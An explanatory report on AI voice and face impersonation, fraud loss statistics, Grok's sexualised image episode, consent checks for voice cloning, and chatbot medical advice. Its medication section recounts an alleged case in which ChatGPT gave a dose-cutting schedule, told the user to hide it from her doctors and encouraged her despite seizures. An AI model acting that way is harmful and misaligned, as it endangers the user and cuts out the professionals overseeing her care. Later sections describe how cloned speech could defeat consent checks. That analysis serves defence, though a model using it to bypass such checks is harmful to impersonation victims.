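# Limiting AI impersonation of real people and unsafe medical and legal advice

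## The two kinds of misuse and who can limit them

A generative model is a program that produces new text, speech, images or video after training on a very large number of examples. ChatGPT, for example, answers typed questions in prose. Other products read a script aloud in a chosen voice, or replace one face with another in a video. A model's developer is the organisation that trains it, the deployer is the one that offers it to the public in a product or service, and the user is whoever types or speaks to that product. OpenAI is both developer and deployer, because it trains the models behind ChatGPT and runs the service. A small firm that sells audiobook narration may instead rent its speech model from another company and know very little about how it was trained.

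Two uses of AI products can do serious harm. The first is impersonation, which means presenting generated speech, images, video or text as coming from a real, identifiable person who did not agree to it. The impersonator copies the person's likeness, the features that others recognise them by, mainly voice and face. A deepfake is audio or video that shows a real person saying or doing something they never said or did. The second use is asking a chatbot the medical and legal questions that people once took to a licensed professional. The danger comes mostly from individual advice, which recommends what a particular person should do, rather than from general information about a drug or a law.

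An impersonator usually means harm, and the victim is a third person, such as a mother who pays a ransom or an employee who sends company money to a stranger using a fake video of the director. Someone who asks a chatbot about a prescription or an eviction notice usually means well and is the one at risk. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a synthesis of scientific evidence for policymakers, divides risks in a similar way. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists its categories as malicious use, malfunctions and broader "systemic" risks. Deepfakes fall under malicious use, according to ASIS International's *2026 international safety report*, while the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *International AI safety report 2026*, gives misleading information as its example of a malfunction. "Malfunction"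 is a slightly awkward word for bad advice, though, because a dangerous medical answer often comes out of a long, ordinary conversation in which the user's hopes play as large a part as the model's errors.

This difference determines how much refusal can help. A service that requires evidence of the speaker's consent before cloning a voice can turn away a fraudster and still serve an actor who wants a copy of her own voice. The script would not distinguish them, since a cry for help could also come from a radio play. Medical questions offer no similar test. A patient who will act alone on an account of how doctors withdraw a drug types the same question as one who will take the answer to her next appointment, and patients may not know in advance which they will do. If the service refuses both, they still have the symptom that prompted the question. A deployer can therefore usually do more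 good by changing the answer than by withholding it.

This tendency has exceptions on both sides. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) covers a lawsuit in which a woman alleges that her former boyfriend used a chatbot to write false clinical-style reports portraying her as disturbed and dangerous, then sent them to her family, colleagues and clients. In the case she describes, the language is medical, but the user is malicious and the victim is someone else, so refusal suits it well. Barriers to impersonation can also burden honest people. In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) tested a check in which people on camera turn their heads or cover part of their faces. In a small trial with six volunteers, it rejected 11.1% of the genuine sessions.

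### How a model copies a voice, a face or a way of writing

A voice clone is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person from a recording of that person. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes how one is usually made. A program called a speaker encoder reduces the recording to a speaker embedding, a list of numbers describing how the person sounds. An acoustic model uses the embedding and a new text to compute the sound features of those words in that voice. A vocoder then turns the features into audible sound.

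The list has a fixed length however long the recording runs. In *Confucius4-TTS* (2026), a system that clones voices across languages, the encoder does not need a transcript of the recording either. The speech model builds its output from small units of sound, and estimates the probability of each next unit y_t as

P(y_t | e, text, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

where e is the speaker embedding and the earlier y's are the units already produced. Keep e and change the text, and the same voice speaks a sentence that its owner never spoke.

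The copy is imperfect because the speaker embedding, e, holds more than identity. In the *ZONOS2 Technical Report* (2026), the embedding has 1,024 numbers, which also carry traces of background noise, pauses and even the exact words of the sample. ZONOS2's developers found that they needed a statistical filter that favours differences between speakers before they could train high-quality cloning. Sun and colleagues note that noisy samples, emotion and accents that are rare in the training data still cause problems.

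The recording is easy to get. Current systems need a clip of 3 to 10 seconds, according to *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026). Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, cites a test by the security firm McAfee in which three seconds of audio gave an 85% match to the speaker. Few people could keep every clip that long off the internet, so advice to post less can help only a little.

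A related technique, voice conversion, takes one person's speech and makes it sound like someone else's voice while keeping the words. Both techniques have many legitimate uses, including film dubbing, games and aids for people with disabilities. This is one reason developers keep building them, and why a blanket ban would also hurt people who use them harmlessly.

Even if a developer leaves voice cloning out of a model, anyone who has a copy and can train it further may be able to add it. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) does this with a model that makes video with sound but offers no control over whose voice speaks. After adding one layer and a fairly short round of further training, the model could clone voices, and it beat five specialised systems on voice similarity in a test with 30 speakers.

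Face replacement follows much the same pattern. *BabelFake* (2026) distinguishes face swapping, which puts a new identity on a moving face, from lip synchronisation, which alters only the mouth to fit a soundtrack, and portrait animation, which builds a whole performance from a single picture. Early face-swapping systems had to learn each identity separately. *ID-Eraser* (2026) explains that most current ones extract a compact description of the source face and inject it into the target picture as the model generates it, so one system works for any face.

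For live video, the software has to swap the face many times a second. In the system described in *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a single image supplies the identity, and video of the impostor supplies the expression, gaze, head movement, lighting and background. The model therefore has to generate only the region around the face and keep only a short stretch of earlier frames in memory. It reached 20 frames a second on one consumer graphics card and stayed stable for up to ten minutes, long enough for many business calls. Because the swapped face smiles and nods when the impostor does, natural responses are weak evidence that a caller is genuine.

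Writing style is the weakest of the three imitations, at least when measured. The simplest method is to give a language model samples of a person's writing and ask for more like it. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tried this with six models available in January 2026 and 100 Amazon reviewers chosen for their unusually consistent style. They judged the results with software that places texts by the same author close together. Most of the models fell short. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came closest, but it had largely copied the samples. Its reviews contained 743 sentences identical to ones in the samples, while the writers' own reviews repeated each other 58 times. Telling it not to copy reduced the number only to 690.

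Earlier papers reached similar results. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found that models struggle to imitate everyday authors, and *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) found that prompted imitations by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, did not get past authorship-checking software. However, Gupta and Ishihara cite work by Alperin and colleagues in which more deliberate impersonation fooled such software in up to 78% of attempts, and they recommend repeating these tests as models improve. In practice, hardly anyone who gets a message that appears to be from a manager or a sister runs it through authorship software, so a text that sounds roughly right and comes from a plausible account may be enough to fool them.

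### Borrowed authority

Impersonation and bad advice can look alike when the supposed speaker is a doctor or lawyer, so it helps to distinguish three situations.

Cloning a real cardiologist's face to sell a supplement is impersonation if the cardiologist didn't consent, just as cloning a daughter's voice is if she didn't. The cardiologist is a victim along with the customers.

A chatbot can claim to be a licensed physician without impersonating a particular person. The claim is false regardless of the advice that follows, because only people can hold medical licences. A deployer can forbid the claim while still allowing the chatbot to answer medical questions. A classifier, a model that sorts requests or answers into categories such as allowed and prohibited, could check for such claims.

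The hard case is a chatbot that gives individual advice without claiming a licence. Several lawsuits concern roughly this. CBS News's *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports on a man's suit in California, which alleges that ChatGPT broke state law by advising him on treatment. Other complaints are borderline. One, quoted in Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*, accuses ChatGPT of "presenting itself as an expert in dosing and interactions". A claim of expertise is looser than a claim to hold a licence, and a reader may trust a confident, detailed answer that makes neither claim. A rule against false credentials would therefore leave most of the danger in place.

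### A call about a kidnapped daughter

One morning in May, Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, answered a call from an unknown number. According to Arshad, a man said that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, then played what sounded like the daughter sobbing and apologising. He told Del Mastro not to speak, asked whether anyone was with her and ordered her out of the house. She obeyed him for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico from several places. When her daughter didn't appear at the promised meeting point, Del Mastro called her and learned that she had been at work all day.

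Police are still investigating, and the cloning is an inference from how the voice sounded. If it is right, somebody had to find a recording, most likely on social media, and feed it to a cloning service or to a model on their own computer. A service could have asked for proof of the speaker's consent, but in March 2025 the testing organisation Consumer Reports found that four of six popular products asked users only to tick a box. The telephone company, which is the platform in this case, carried the call and might have flagged the number. The firms that moved the money could have questioned each transfer.

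Del Mastro herself could have made the most decisive check, a call to her daughter's own number, but the caller's instructions kept her from doing so. Such instructions seem to be standard practice. CyberSec24's *FTC Warns Families About Grandkid Emergency Scams* (2026) summarises a warning from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that such callers demand secrecy and quick payment by wire transfer, cryptocurrency, payment app or gift card. A code word agreed within the family beforehand would have served the same purpose more quickly.

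### A question about a medicine

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, took lamotrigine to prevent epileptic seizures. According to *אל תספרי לרופא* ("Don't tell the doctor"; Gueta, 2026), she feared the drug was making it hard to find words in English, which she needed for job interviews. Amazon had laid her off in November 2025, and she had to find a new employer within months to keep her immigration status.

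The account of what happened next comes mainly from the lawsuit her parents filed against OpenAI in October 2026, and it remains an allegation. In conversations in Chinese, ChatGPT gave her a schedule for cutting her dose from 400 mg a day to nothing in 25 days. No doctor had prescribed it. The chatbot told her to keep the plan from her doctors and encouraged her to continue after she began having seizures. She died in February 2026. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) reports that doctors called the reduction unsafe and said it could trigger seizures. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports the parents' argument that designing the schedule amounted to practising medicine without a licence. OpenAI has replied that the version she used is no longer available and that it has since improved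 the chatbot's responses in sensitive and urgent situations.

Her question was reasonable. A useful answer would have taken her trouble with words seriously, warned her against reducing the drug on her own and helped her raise the problem with her neurologist before the interviews. OpenAI also had earlier chances to intervene. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes an exchange about a different drug, an antidepressant, in which Wan asked whether she could cut up the pills without telling the doctor. ChatGPT replied that she absolutely could, and called this a common method of "self-initiated dosage adjustment", a term that several medical professionals said they had never heard. By 2025 she was sending more than 1,500 messages a week. She also sent her doctor messages, written with ChatGPT's help, asking for lower doses. The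 doctor could have asked what was worrying her and where she was getting advice, though the messages may not have looked alarming.

No one can know whether a flat refusal would have saved her. She would still have been afraid about her English as the interviews approached.

### Where someone could have stepped in

| Who | In the cloned-voice call | In the question about a medicine |
|---|---|---|
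| Developer | Limit who can obtain a model that clones voices | Train the model to refer changes of dose to the prescriber and to treat seizures as urgent |
| Deployer | Ask for proof of the speaker's consent and keep a record of who made each clone | Recognise a plan to stop a medicine, and follow warning signs from one conversation to the next |
| Platform | Flag or block the suspicious call | Little: the chat service is itself the channel |
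| Bank or payment firm | Delay the transfer and question the sender | Nothing |
| Professional | Little before the money has gone | Ask about side effects and chatbot use, and offer a supervised change |
| Recipient | Ring the relative on a known number, or ask for the code word | Check with a doctor or pharmacist before acting |

Each of these parties sees only part of what is happening. A cloning service has the recording and the script but doesn't know who will hear the result. A payment firm sees money going abroad but doesn't hear the call. In the case of the call, any one of them can still stop the fraud, because it has to get past all of them. An impostor who runs a model on his own computer avoids the deployer's check but still needs a telephone line, a frightened listener and a way to collect the money.

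With the medicine question, far fewer parties can intervene between the request and the harm. One company trained the model, ran the service and held the entire conversation, including the reports of seizures. The only other party with the knowledge to object was the doctor, whom the chatbot allegedly advised Wan not to inform. Preventing harm therefore falls mostly to the deployer, in the situation where refusal, its simplest tool, works worst. But unlike a bank or a telephone company, the deployer is talking to the person at risk, so it can ask her what is wrong and urge her to tell someone else.

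## Estimating the harm done by impersonation

How much a deployer should spend on preventing impersonation depends on how much harm impersonation does, and nobody has a reliable total. For fraud, the best starting point is the Internet Crime Complaint Center, the FBI office that collects reports of online crime from the public. Its report for 2025 was the first to give losses from AI-related scams, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026).

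The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* counts 22,364 complaints labelled "AI Related", with losses of $893 million. These made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints and bore 39% of the losses.

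### What the $893 million consists of

Much of this money may be unrelated to impersonation. The table groups the FBI's figures by type of crime and adds a judgement about whether each type requires the fraudster to pose as a real, identifiable person.

| Type of crime | Complaints | Losses | Does it involve posing as a real person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | Sometimes, as in a fake celebrity endorsement |
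| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | Usually an executive or a supplier |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | Rarely, except in calls from a "relative in distress" (over $5 million) |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million | Unclear |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | Sometimes, though the official may be invented |
| All other listed types | 7,428 | $97.6 million | Mostly unclear |
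| No listed type | 8,868 | $94.8 million | Unknown |

Except for distress calls, the rows don't overlap, because the FBI gives each complaint only one crime type. The FBI counts distress calls as confidence and romance fraud, so adding their $5 million to the $19 million for that category could count the same money twice. Those calls may not all have used a cloned voice, since a stranger sobbing on a bad line can also fool a parent. The last row is what remains after subtracting the crime types the FBI lists from the total, and it contains two-fifths of the complaints.

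Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the losses, so the estimate depends mostly on how much of that fraud involved impersonation. The FBI describes two uses of AI. Some swindlers have a chatbot write thousands of conversations, each slightly different, to keep victims interested. Others run "investment clubs" promoted with generated videos and voices of celebrities, chief executives or other trusted figures. Only the fake videos and voices are impersonation, and the FBI doesn't divide the $632 million between the two uses.

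Most of the $12.6 million lost to employment fraud probably came from job-seekers, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the cost of fake applicants. The FBI defines employment fraud as a crime against people who believe they have been hired and then lose money. It illustrates the figure with job applicants who disguise their voices in online interviews, but adds that this seems to cause little direct loss, because the applicant generally wants access to the company's network.

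Only part of the $893 million total is clearly impersonation of a real person. Distress calls account for about 0.6% of it. Adding all business email fraud, which nearly always depends on a false identity, raises the share to about 4%, or $35 million. If all the investment fraud had also followed a fake celebrity video, the share would be about 75%. The true share is presumably well below that, but the published figures can't narrow it much further. A deployer who needs one number could use 4% as a rough minimum, but should not present $893 million as the cost of deepfakes.

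### How the FBI counts, and what it misses

The label "AI Related" means that a complaint refers to artificial intelligence, not that an investigator examined a recording and found it to be synthetic. The count depends heavily on what victims believe happened and choose to write down.

That misses many cases. An accountant who pays a false invoice after reading a flawless email may never wonder who or what wrote it. A victim who suspects a cloned voice may be too embarrassed to file a complaint, or may tell only the bank. The FBI also thinks the label misses a lot. It takes the gap between $632 million and the more than $8 billion people lost to investment fraud of all kinds as a sign that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. This doesn't quite follow, because the same gap would appear if most investment swindlers still worked without AI.

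The label also includes cases that don't belong. Someone who loses savings to a fake "AI trading robot" will mention AI in the complaint, even if the robot was a web page with invented profits and nobody used AI to generate anything. Deborah Del Mastro's belief that the sobbing on the telephone was a clone of her daughter's voice is also unconfirmed. Because the press covers voice cloning so widely, some people fooled by a human actor will probably blame AI.

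A little arithmetic shows how much these errors matter. Let R be the recorded loss, c the share of R that really involved generated impersonation, and a the share of all such losses reported to the FBI whose victims mentioned AI. The true reported loss T is then

T = R × c / a

For business email fraud, R is $30.3 million. If c is 0.9, one dollar in ten of that was wrongly attributed to AI. T is then $136 million if victims mentioned AI for one dollar in five (a = 0.2), and $545 million if they did so for one in twenty (a = 0.05). Both values of a are guesses, and neither result includes unreported losses. The estimate depends far more on a than on c, so better evidence about how often victims recognise a fake would help more than removing false attributions. T cannot exceed $3.05 billion, the FBI's figure for business email fraud of every kind.

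The figures can't yet show a trend either, because the FBI did not record the label in 2023 or 2024. If the 2026 number is higher, some of the increase will come from victims who have learned to suspect AI, and it will be hard to separate them from victims of new fraud.

### Two frauds against companies

Police and court documents on individual cases better show how victims lose the money. The best-known case began in January 2024, when an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong received an email that seemed to come from the chief financial officer at the British head office. It invited him to a group video meeting about confidential transactions. Fortune (2024) reported that he set aside his doubts and sent $25.6 million in 15 transfers. Arup confirmed that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images. The employee discovered the fraud when he checked with the head office. About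 a week passed between the first contact and the company's own inquiries.

The police believed that the fraudsters had made the meeting in advance from public videos of the officer, according to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator in June 2024. People often retell the case as a live deepfake, but nobody on the screen interacted with the employee. The fraudsters gave their instruction, ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the remaining orders through a messaging app. A question to the supposed finance chief might have exposed them, though it might not have if they had used the live face-swapping software of 2026.

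The same answer shows that two counts of the same crime can differ widely. The legislator cited a study that had reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2024. The police, who had kept separate statistics since 2023, knew of three cases by the end of May 2024. One was the Arup fraud. In another, a gang used face-swapping to apply for loans, and in the third, a trading company lost nearly HK$4 million (about $500,000) after a half-hour video meeting with a "fake boss". The study may have counted attempts while the police counted complaints, but its growth rate is hard to interpret without knowing what it counted.

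The second case is much larger, though prosecutors have yet to prove it. On November 5, 2026, they unsealed an indictment in New York against three people arrested in Spain and the United Kingdom, whose extradition is pending. Prosecutors call the technology "super intelligence" in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), while news reports call it AI.

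ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) describes the method alleged in the indictment. Between July 2024 and February 2026, the group contacted employees, posing as their chief executive, and asked for help with a confidential deal, using AI to imitate the executive's voice or image on calls. The impersonator then told the employee to contact lawyers at a large international firm who were supposedly working on the deal, and the group impersonated those lawyers too. Finally, the employee received instructions to wire a large sum to an account that the group controlled. The fake lawyers were the clever part of the scheme, because they gave a nervous employee someone to ask for a second opinion.

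Prosecutors put the losses at more than $129 million. They itemise six losses, which total $31.9 million and range from $2.7 million, from a bank in Rhode Island, to $11.6 million, from a financial technology company in the United Kingdom. The group targeted thousands of companies, according to CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies*, so most attempts presumably failed. Because each success brings in about $5 million, such a fraud can be profitable despite many failures.

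If the allegations are true, they also suggest that the FBI's label misses a good deal of business fraud. Over about 20 months, this one group took more than four times what the FBI recorded for all AI-related business email fraud in 2025. The comparison is rough, since the periods differ and some victims were outside the United States. But the five American victims on the list lost $20.4 million, two-thirds of the FBI's figure for the year. This group may have been responsible for a remarkable share of the country's losses, but it seems likelier that many companies didn't mention AI when they reported theirs.

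### Sexual images of real people

Loss figures are close to useless for measuring harm to victims when no payment is involved. The FBI received 763 AI-related complaints of harassment and stalking, with losses totaling $1.4 million, less than a single wire transfer in many corporate frauds. The losses in its 214 AI-related complaints about crimes against children totaled $9,866.

The largest known episode involves Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which users of the social network X can summon in a public reply. According to The Independent, on December 29, 2025, X gave users a feature for altering real photographs that would undress the people in them or put them in bikinis and sexual poses. X limited the feature to paying users on January 9 and added technical restrictions on January 14.

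*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains why abuse could grow so fast. Making and spreading such an image used to take four steps: finding a suitable tool, obtaining a picture of the target, generating the fake in private and posting it somewhere public. On X, the tool and usually the picture were already there, and Grok generated the image and published it in a single public reply. The request was often public too, so viewers could see that the image was fake, which shows that this kind of harm doesn't depend on deceiving anyone.

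Estimates of how many sexualised images Grok produced differ widely. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok produced between December 29 and January 8. It classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised and scaled this up to about 3 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The New York Times (2026) ran two AI models over 525,000 images that Grok posted in the first week of January, one to detect women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual. Reporters then checked a selection by hand. The newspaper estimated that Grok posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days, or 41% of the total.

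These two results are closer than they look. The newspaper's figure works out at 200,000 images a day and covers only women, while the Center's works out at about 270,000 a day and also includes men and children. The 65% has a margin of error of less than one percentage point because it comes from a random sample of 20,000. The estimate for children is less precise. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000, but with so few cases, the true total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 because of sampling error alone.

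A larger uncertainty is whether the people shown had agreed to the edits. The Center did not assess this, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. Some users ask for flattering or revealing pictures of themselves, so 3 million is an estimate of sexualised images, not of victims. The detection company Copyleaks tried to identify only non-consensual images. On December 31 it found roughly one a minute in the stream it observed, as Indicator reported. That would be about 1,400 a day, or about 1/190 of the Center's daily average. Copyleaks called its estimate conservative, and it saw only part of what Grok was posting.

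Fontana and colleagues provide the most careful figure, but for a later period, February 19 to March 27, 2026, after the restrictions. They repeatedly collected the most recent conversations on Grok's public replies page. About 50,000 of the 2 million conversations included a generated image that they could still retrieve. An AI model judged whether the user had asked for a sexual image of a real person and whether Grok had complied, and the researchers then used human annotators to correct the result. The model flagged 2,643 conversations, and the corrected estimate was about 1,500, or 3% of the conversations with a retrievable image.

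The human check evidently mattered, since the model alone would have given a rate over 5%. Both earlier estimates also relied on AI to classify images, so they may contain similar errors, although the newspaper checked some of the images by hand.

The fall from 65% to 3% doesn't show how well the restrictions worked, because the Center counted any sexualised image, while Fontana and colleagues counted only conversations in which someone explicitly asked for a sexual image of a real person and got one. Fontana and colleagues also lost 1,436 conversations whose pictures were no longer available, perhaps because X or the users had deleted the worst ones. Their study does establish that the abuse continued throughout the five weeks, long after X had promised to stop it.

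Most requests (86%) concerned a single person, and 81% of the targets appeared to be women. Content creators made up 25% of the targets, celebrities 24% and private individuals 23%. Many requests were for something short of nudity. More revealing clothing was requested in 60% of cases, and 42% asked for clothes to be removed or for more nudity, with some asking for both. A deployer who measures only fully nude images would miss a large part of these requests.

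A count of images also doesn't measure how much harm each one does. Fontana and colleagues cite earlier interviews with 75 people about sexual images made or shared without consent. The interviews found social rupture, isolation and a sense of existential threat, as well as immediate distress. A picture of an actress that a million strangers see and a picture of a schoolteacher that her pupils pass around each add one to the total. The teacher may well suffer more, but counting posts or views would not show this.

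### False statements by public figures

Elections pose a similar problem. A voter who saw a fabricated speech by a candidate before the US midterms of November 2026 lost no money and had little reason to complain to the FBI. The candidate may have lost votes, or only the time it took to deny the speech, but fraud totals include neither loss.

Another way to estimate the harm is to count impersonations. Hong Kong's police recorded 21 online deepfake videos of government officials or celebrities from November 2023 to May 2024, 20 of them in the first three months. Members of the public reported 19, and the police found the other two. The platforms removed all 21 at the police's request, and the police had received no reports of anyone losing money as a direct result.

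The count of 21 includes only videos that somebody recognised as fake and reported, so the most convincing ones are the most likely to be missing. It therefore doesn't show that the threat was small or had passed. It also doesn't measure how many people watched each video or believed it. For a false political statement, one would want to know the size of the audience, the share that believed it, how many of those believers later saw a correction, and whether anyone voted differently. The effect on votes is very hard to measure because it requires a comparison with similar voters who never saw the fake. Most people count videos instead, probably because it is easier.

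### Lists of incidents

Another approach is to collect published cases of all kinds and look for patterns. Google DeepMind's 2024 study of misuse did this with about 200 incidents reported between January 2023 and March 2024, and found that manipulating a person's likeness was among the most common tactics. This finding was useful because much of the discussion at the time concerned more exotic dangers. But published cases are a poor measure of frequency because they seem to include only a small share of incidents. In 2025, the FBI received more than a hundred times as many AI-related complaints from the public as there were incidents in the study.

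Such a list contains the cases that journalists found worth reporting, so it will over-represent famous victims, new techniques, very large sums and countries with a large English-language press. Journalists are more likely to report a fake video call showing a finance director's face than a pensioner's loss of $3,000. The unit of counting is also arbitrary, since the Grok episode could be recorded as one incident or as 3 million.

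Newer and larger collections don't necessarily fix this. For example, Resemble AI, a company that sells voice technology, runs an incident database with an entry titled *Reported AI Voice Cloning Contributed to Business Email Scam Losses*. The entry records a press article about more than $3 billion lost to business email fraud in 2025, and attributes a $250 million increase in those losses to voice cloning and deepfake calls. The $3 billion is the FBI's total for all business email fraud. Cases in which victims mentioned AI made up $30 million of it, about an eighth of the claimed increase. The FBI probably undercounts, but its figures don't support blaming AI for the whole increase. The entry also mentions the Arup fraud and a British energy firm's loss of €220,000 in 2019, so anyone adding up the database could easily count those cases again.

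For someone running a service, the descriptions in incident lists are more useful than statistics drawn from them. A company that learns of a single alleged case in which fake lawyers vouched for a fake chief executive can change its payment rules the same week. The same trick would take years to show up in an annual total, if it ever did.

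## Checking consent before generating a voice or face

A deployer can stop a fake most easily before generating it. Once the user has the file, they can play it over the phone or post it anywhere, and the deployer may never find out. How much the deployer can do beforehand depends mainly on whose voice or face it lets people use.

### Whose likeness to allow

The strictest rule is to never generate a real person's voice or face. This suits a service that sells invented voices, whose customers would hardly notice the restriction. On other services, it prevents a narrator from cloning their own voice to correct one sentence of an audiobook without going back to the studio. The deployer still has to work out which requests involve a real person.

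A service can instead let account holders copy only themselves. The narrator can still make her correction, and the service will refuse a fraudster who uploads a clip of somebody else's daughter, as long as the deployer checks. But a studio can't dub a whole cast under this rule, and someone who has lost their voice to illness may have only old recordings and no way to read out a test sentence. Even so, people with speech or hearing difficulties don't necessarily want looser rules. In *Seeing the Voice, Preserving the Self* (2026), a design study, deaf and hard-of-hearing participants were also worried about copying without consent. They proposed explicit consent, openness about synthetic speech and accountability for misuse.

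Allowing users to generate other people's voices and faces with proof of consent makes dubbing possible again, and lets a daughter rebuild her father's voice from home videos with his permission. Checking that proof takes staff time, because somebody has to read the contract or the hospital letter, and some people will submit forgeries. The rule still blocks satire, since few ministers will consent to a sketch about themselves, and some journalism, such as a report that recreates a forged speech to show viewers how it was made.

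The loosest rule lets users generate the voice or face of anyone not on a protected list. OpenAI took roughly this approach to pictures of public figures when it gave ChatGPT its 4o image generator. Jang explains in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the company did not want to decide who was "important enough" to protect, so it let anyone opt out. This keeps satire and news illustration possible. BGR objected that it made deepfakes too easy. An opt-out list also protects only people who know it exists. Many of the people whose pictures were altered with Grok were private individuals, who would have had little reason to opt out beforehand.

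A protected list shouldn't be an absolute block, because public figures sometimes want their own voices copied. GZERO Media's *Hello, yes, this is Scott's AI voice speaking* recalls that Imran Khan, the former prime minister of Pakistan, used AI to deliver a campaign address from prison. A service that refused to copy any politician's voice would have blocked that address as well as impersonations of him.

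Requiring proof of consent seems the best default for realistic voices and video, even though it prevents some satire. Satirists can still hire an impressionist or draw a cartoon, while a private person has no comparable way to undo a convincing fake. A looser rule could be reasonable for obviously unreal pictures of public figures.

### How a voice check works

In *Alania-2*, Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026) describe a consent check in unusual detail. Their company, PatientDesk AI, sells Turkish synthetic speech and runs the check before making what it calls a professional clone, which it trains on one to five minutes of a person's speech.

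The user first uploads recordings of the voice. The service then displays a random sentence, drawn from about three million combinations, and the speaker has 15 minutes to read it aloud in the browser. A speech recogniser confirms that the words are right, which rules out an old clip from social media. Finally, the service computes a speaker embedding for the new reading and compares it with the uploaded recordings. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For embeddings a and b,

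s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. PatientDesk accepts the reading if the score reaches 0.45. In a live test, a different speaker scored 0.20, and the service rejected the reading within three seconds.

Raising the threshold lowers the false acceptance rate, which is the share of impostors who pass. It also raises the false rejection rate, which is the share of honest users who fail, for example because they have a cold or a poor microphone.

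Suppose 10,000 people try to enrol a voice and 200 are impostors. With a false acceptance rate of 1%, two impostors get through. With a false rejection rate of 3%, the service turns away 294 of the 9,800 honest users. It refuses 492 people in all, and about three in five of them are honest, so staff shouldn't treat a refusal as good evidence of fraud.

Letting everyone try once more would help. If each attempt were independent, only about nine honest users would fail twice, and about two more impostors would pass. But someone whose accent or disability causes speech recognition errors will probably fail again for the same reason, so a service also needs a person to review such cases.

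PatientDesk's own error rates are lower, with 0.5% of honest readings refused and 0.45% of impostors accepted. In the example, these rates would mean refusing 49 honest users and accepting about one impostor. But the evidence for them is thin. They come from 13 speakers, whose recordings formed 2,460 pairs from different people but only 84 from the same person. One failure in 84 would be 1.2%, so the 0.5% can't be a simple count and is presumably an estimate. Even with no failures in those 84 pairs, the true refusal rate could be as high as 3.5%.

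A more serious problem is that the false acceptance rate assumes impostors read the sentence in their own voices. An impostor could have another program read it in the victim's voice. PatientDesk's quick "instant" clones reach a similarity of about 0.56 to the real speaker from five seconds of audio and about 0.65 from 20 to 30 seconds. If the consent check scores voices the same way, as it seems to, both would pass easily. The company therefore refuses to synthesise any sentence that is waiting to be read for a consent check, but it can't stop another service or a program on the impostor's computer from doing so. If 20 of the 200 impostors in the example had such a clone and all 20 passed, about 22 impostors would get through instead of two.

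ElevenLabs, a large voice company, gives users of its professional cloning 10 seconds to read a displayed text. This deadline should stop someone from splicing old recordings together by hand, but not someone using a modern speech model, which can produce a five-second sentence in under a second. The check therefore also needs a test for synthetic speech, and such tests make errors too.

A matching voice also doesn't show what the speaker agreed to. A fraudster could ring someone, pretend to be running a survey and ask her to read out a harmless sentence about the weather. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* proposes a better design. Each new sentence refers to the particular use the speaker is agreeing to, and the cloning model can't run until a speech recogniser detects that sentence. If she has to say aloud that a named company may copy her voice, she at least has a chance to question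 the request.

### Why filters miss cases

A consent check works when the user openly asks to copy somebody. If the user doesn't say so, the deployer has to look for real people in the request, the uploaded files or the result.

The simplest filter blocks names. It misses misspellings, nicknames and descriptions such as "the president's wife", and it wrongly blocks requests involving people who share a celebrity's name. It also fails when only a photograph identifies the target, because a request to change "her" clothes contains no name.

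Another filter compares each uploaded face or voice with those of the people on a protected list. This is much harder than a consent check, which compares a voice with only one other. If f is the chance of a false match in one comparison and the list has n people, the chance that an innocent upload matches at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

if the comparisons are independent. With PatientDesk's 0.45% and a list of 500 people, it is about 90%. The deployer would have to set a far stricter threshold, and a noisy or altered sample of a protected person would then slip through more often. At f = 0.01%, a list of 500 wrongly flags about 5% of uploads, but a list of 10,000 flags 63%. A protected list can therefore cover some famous people fairly well, but extending it to everyone who might want protection is another matter. The deployer also has to store a description of each protected person's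 face or voice, whereas PatientDesk computes embeddings for its consent check in memory and keeps none.

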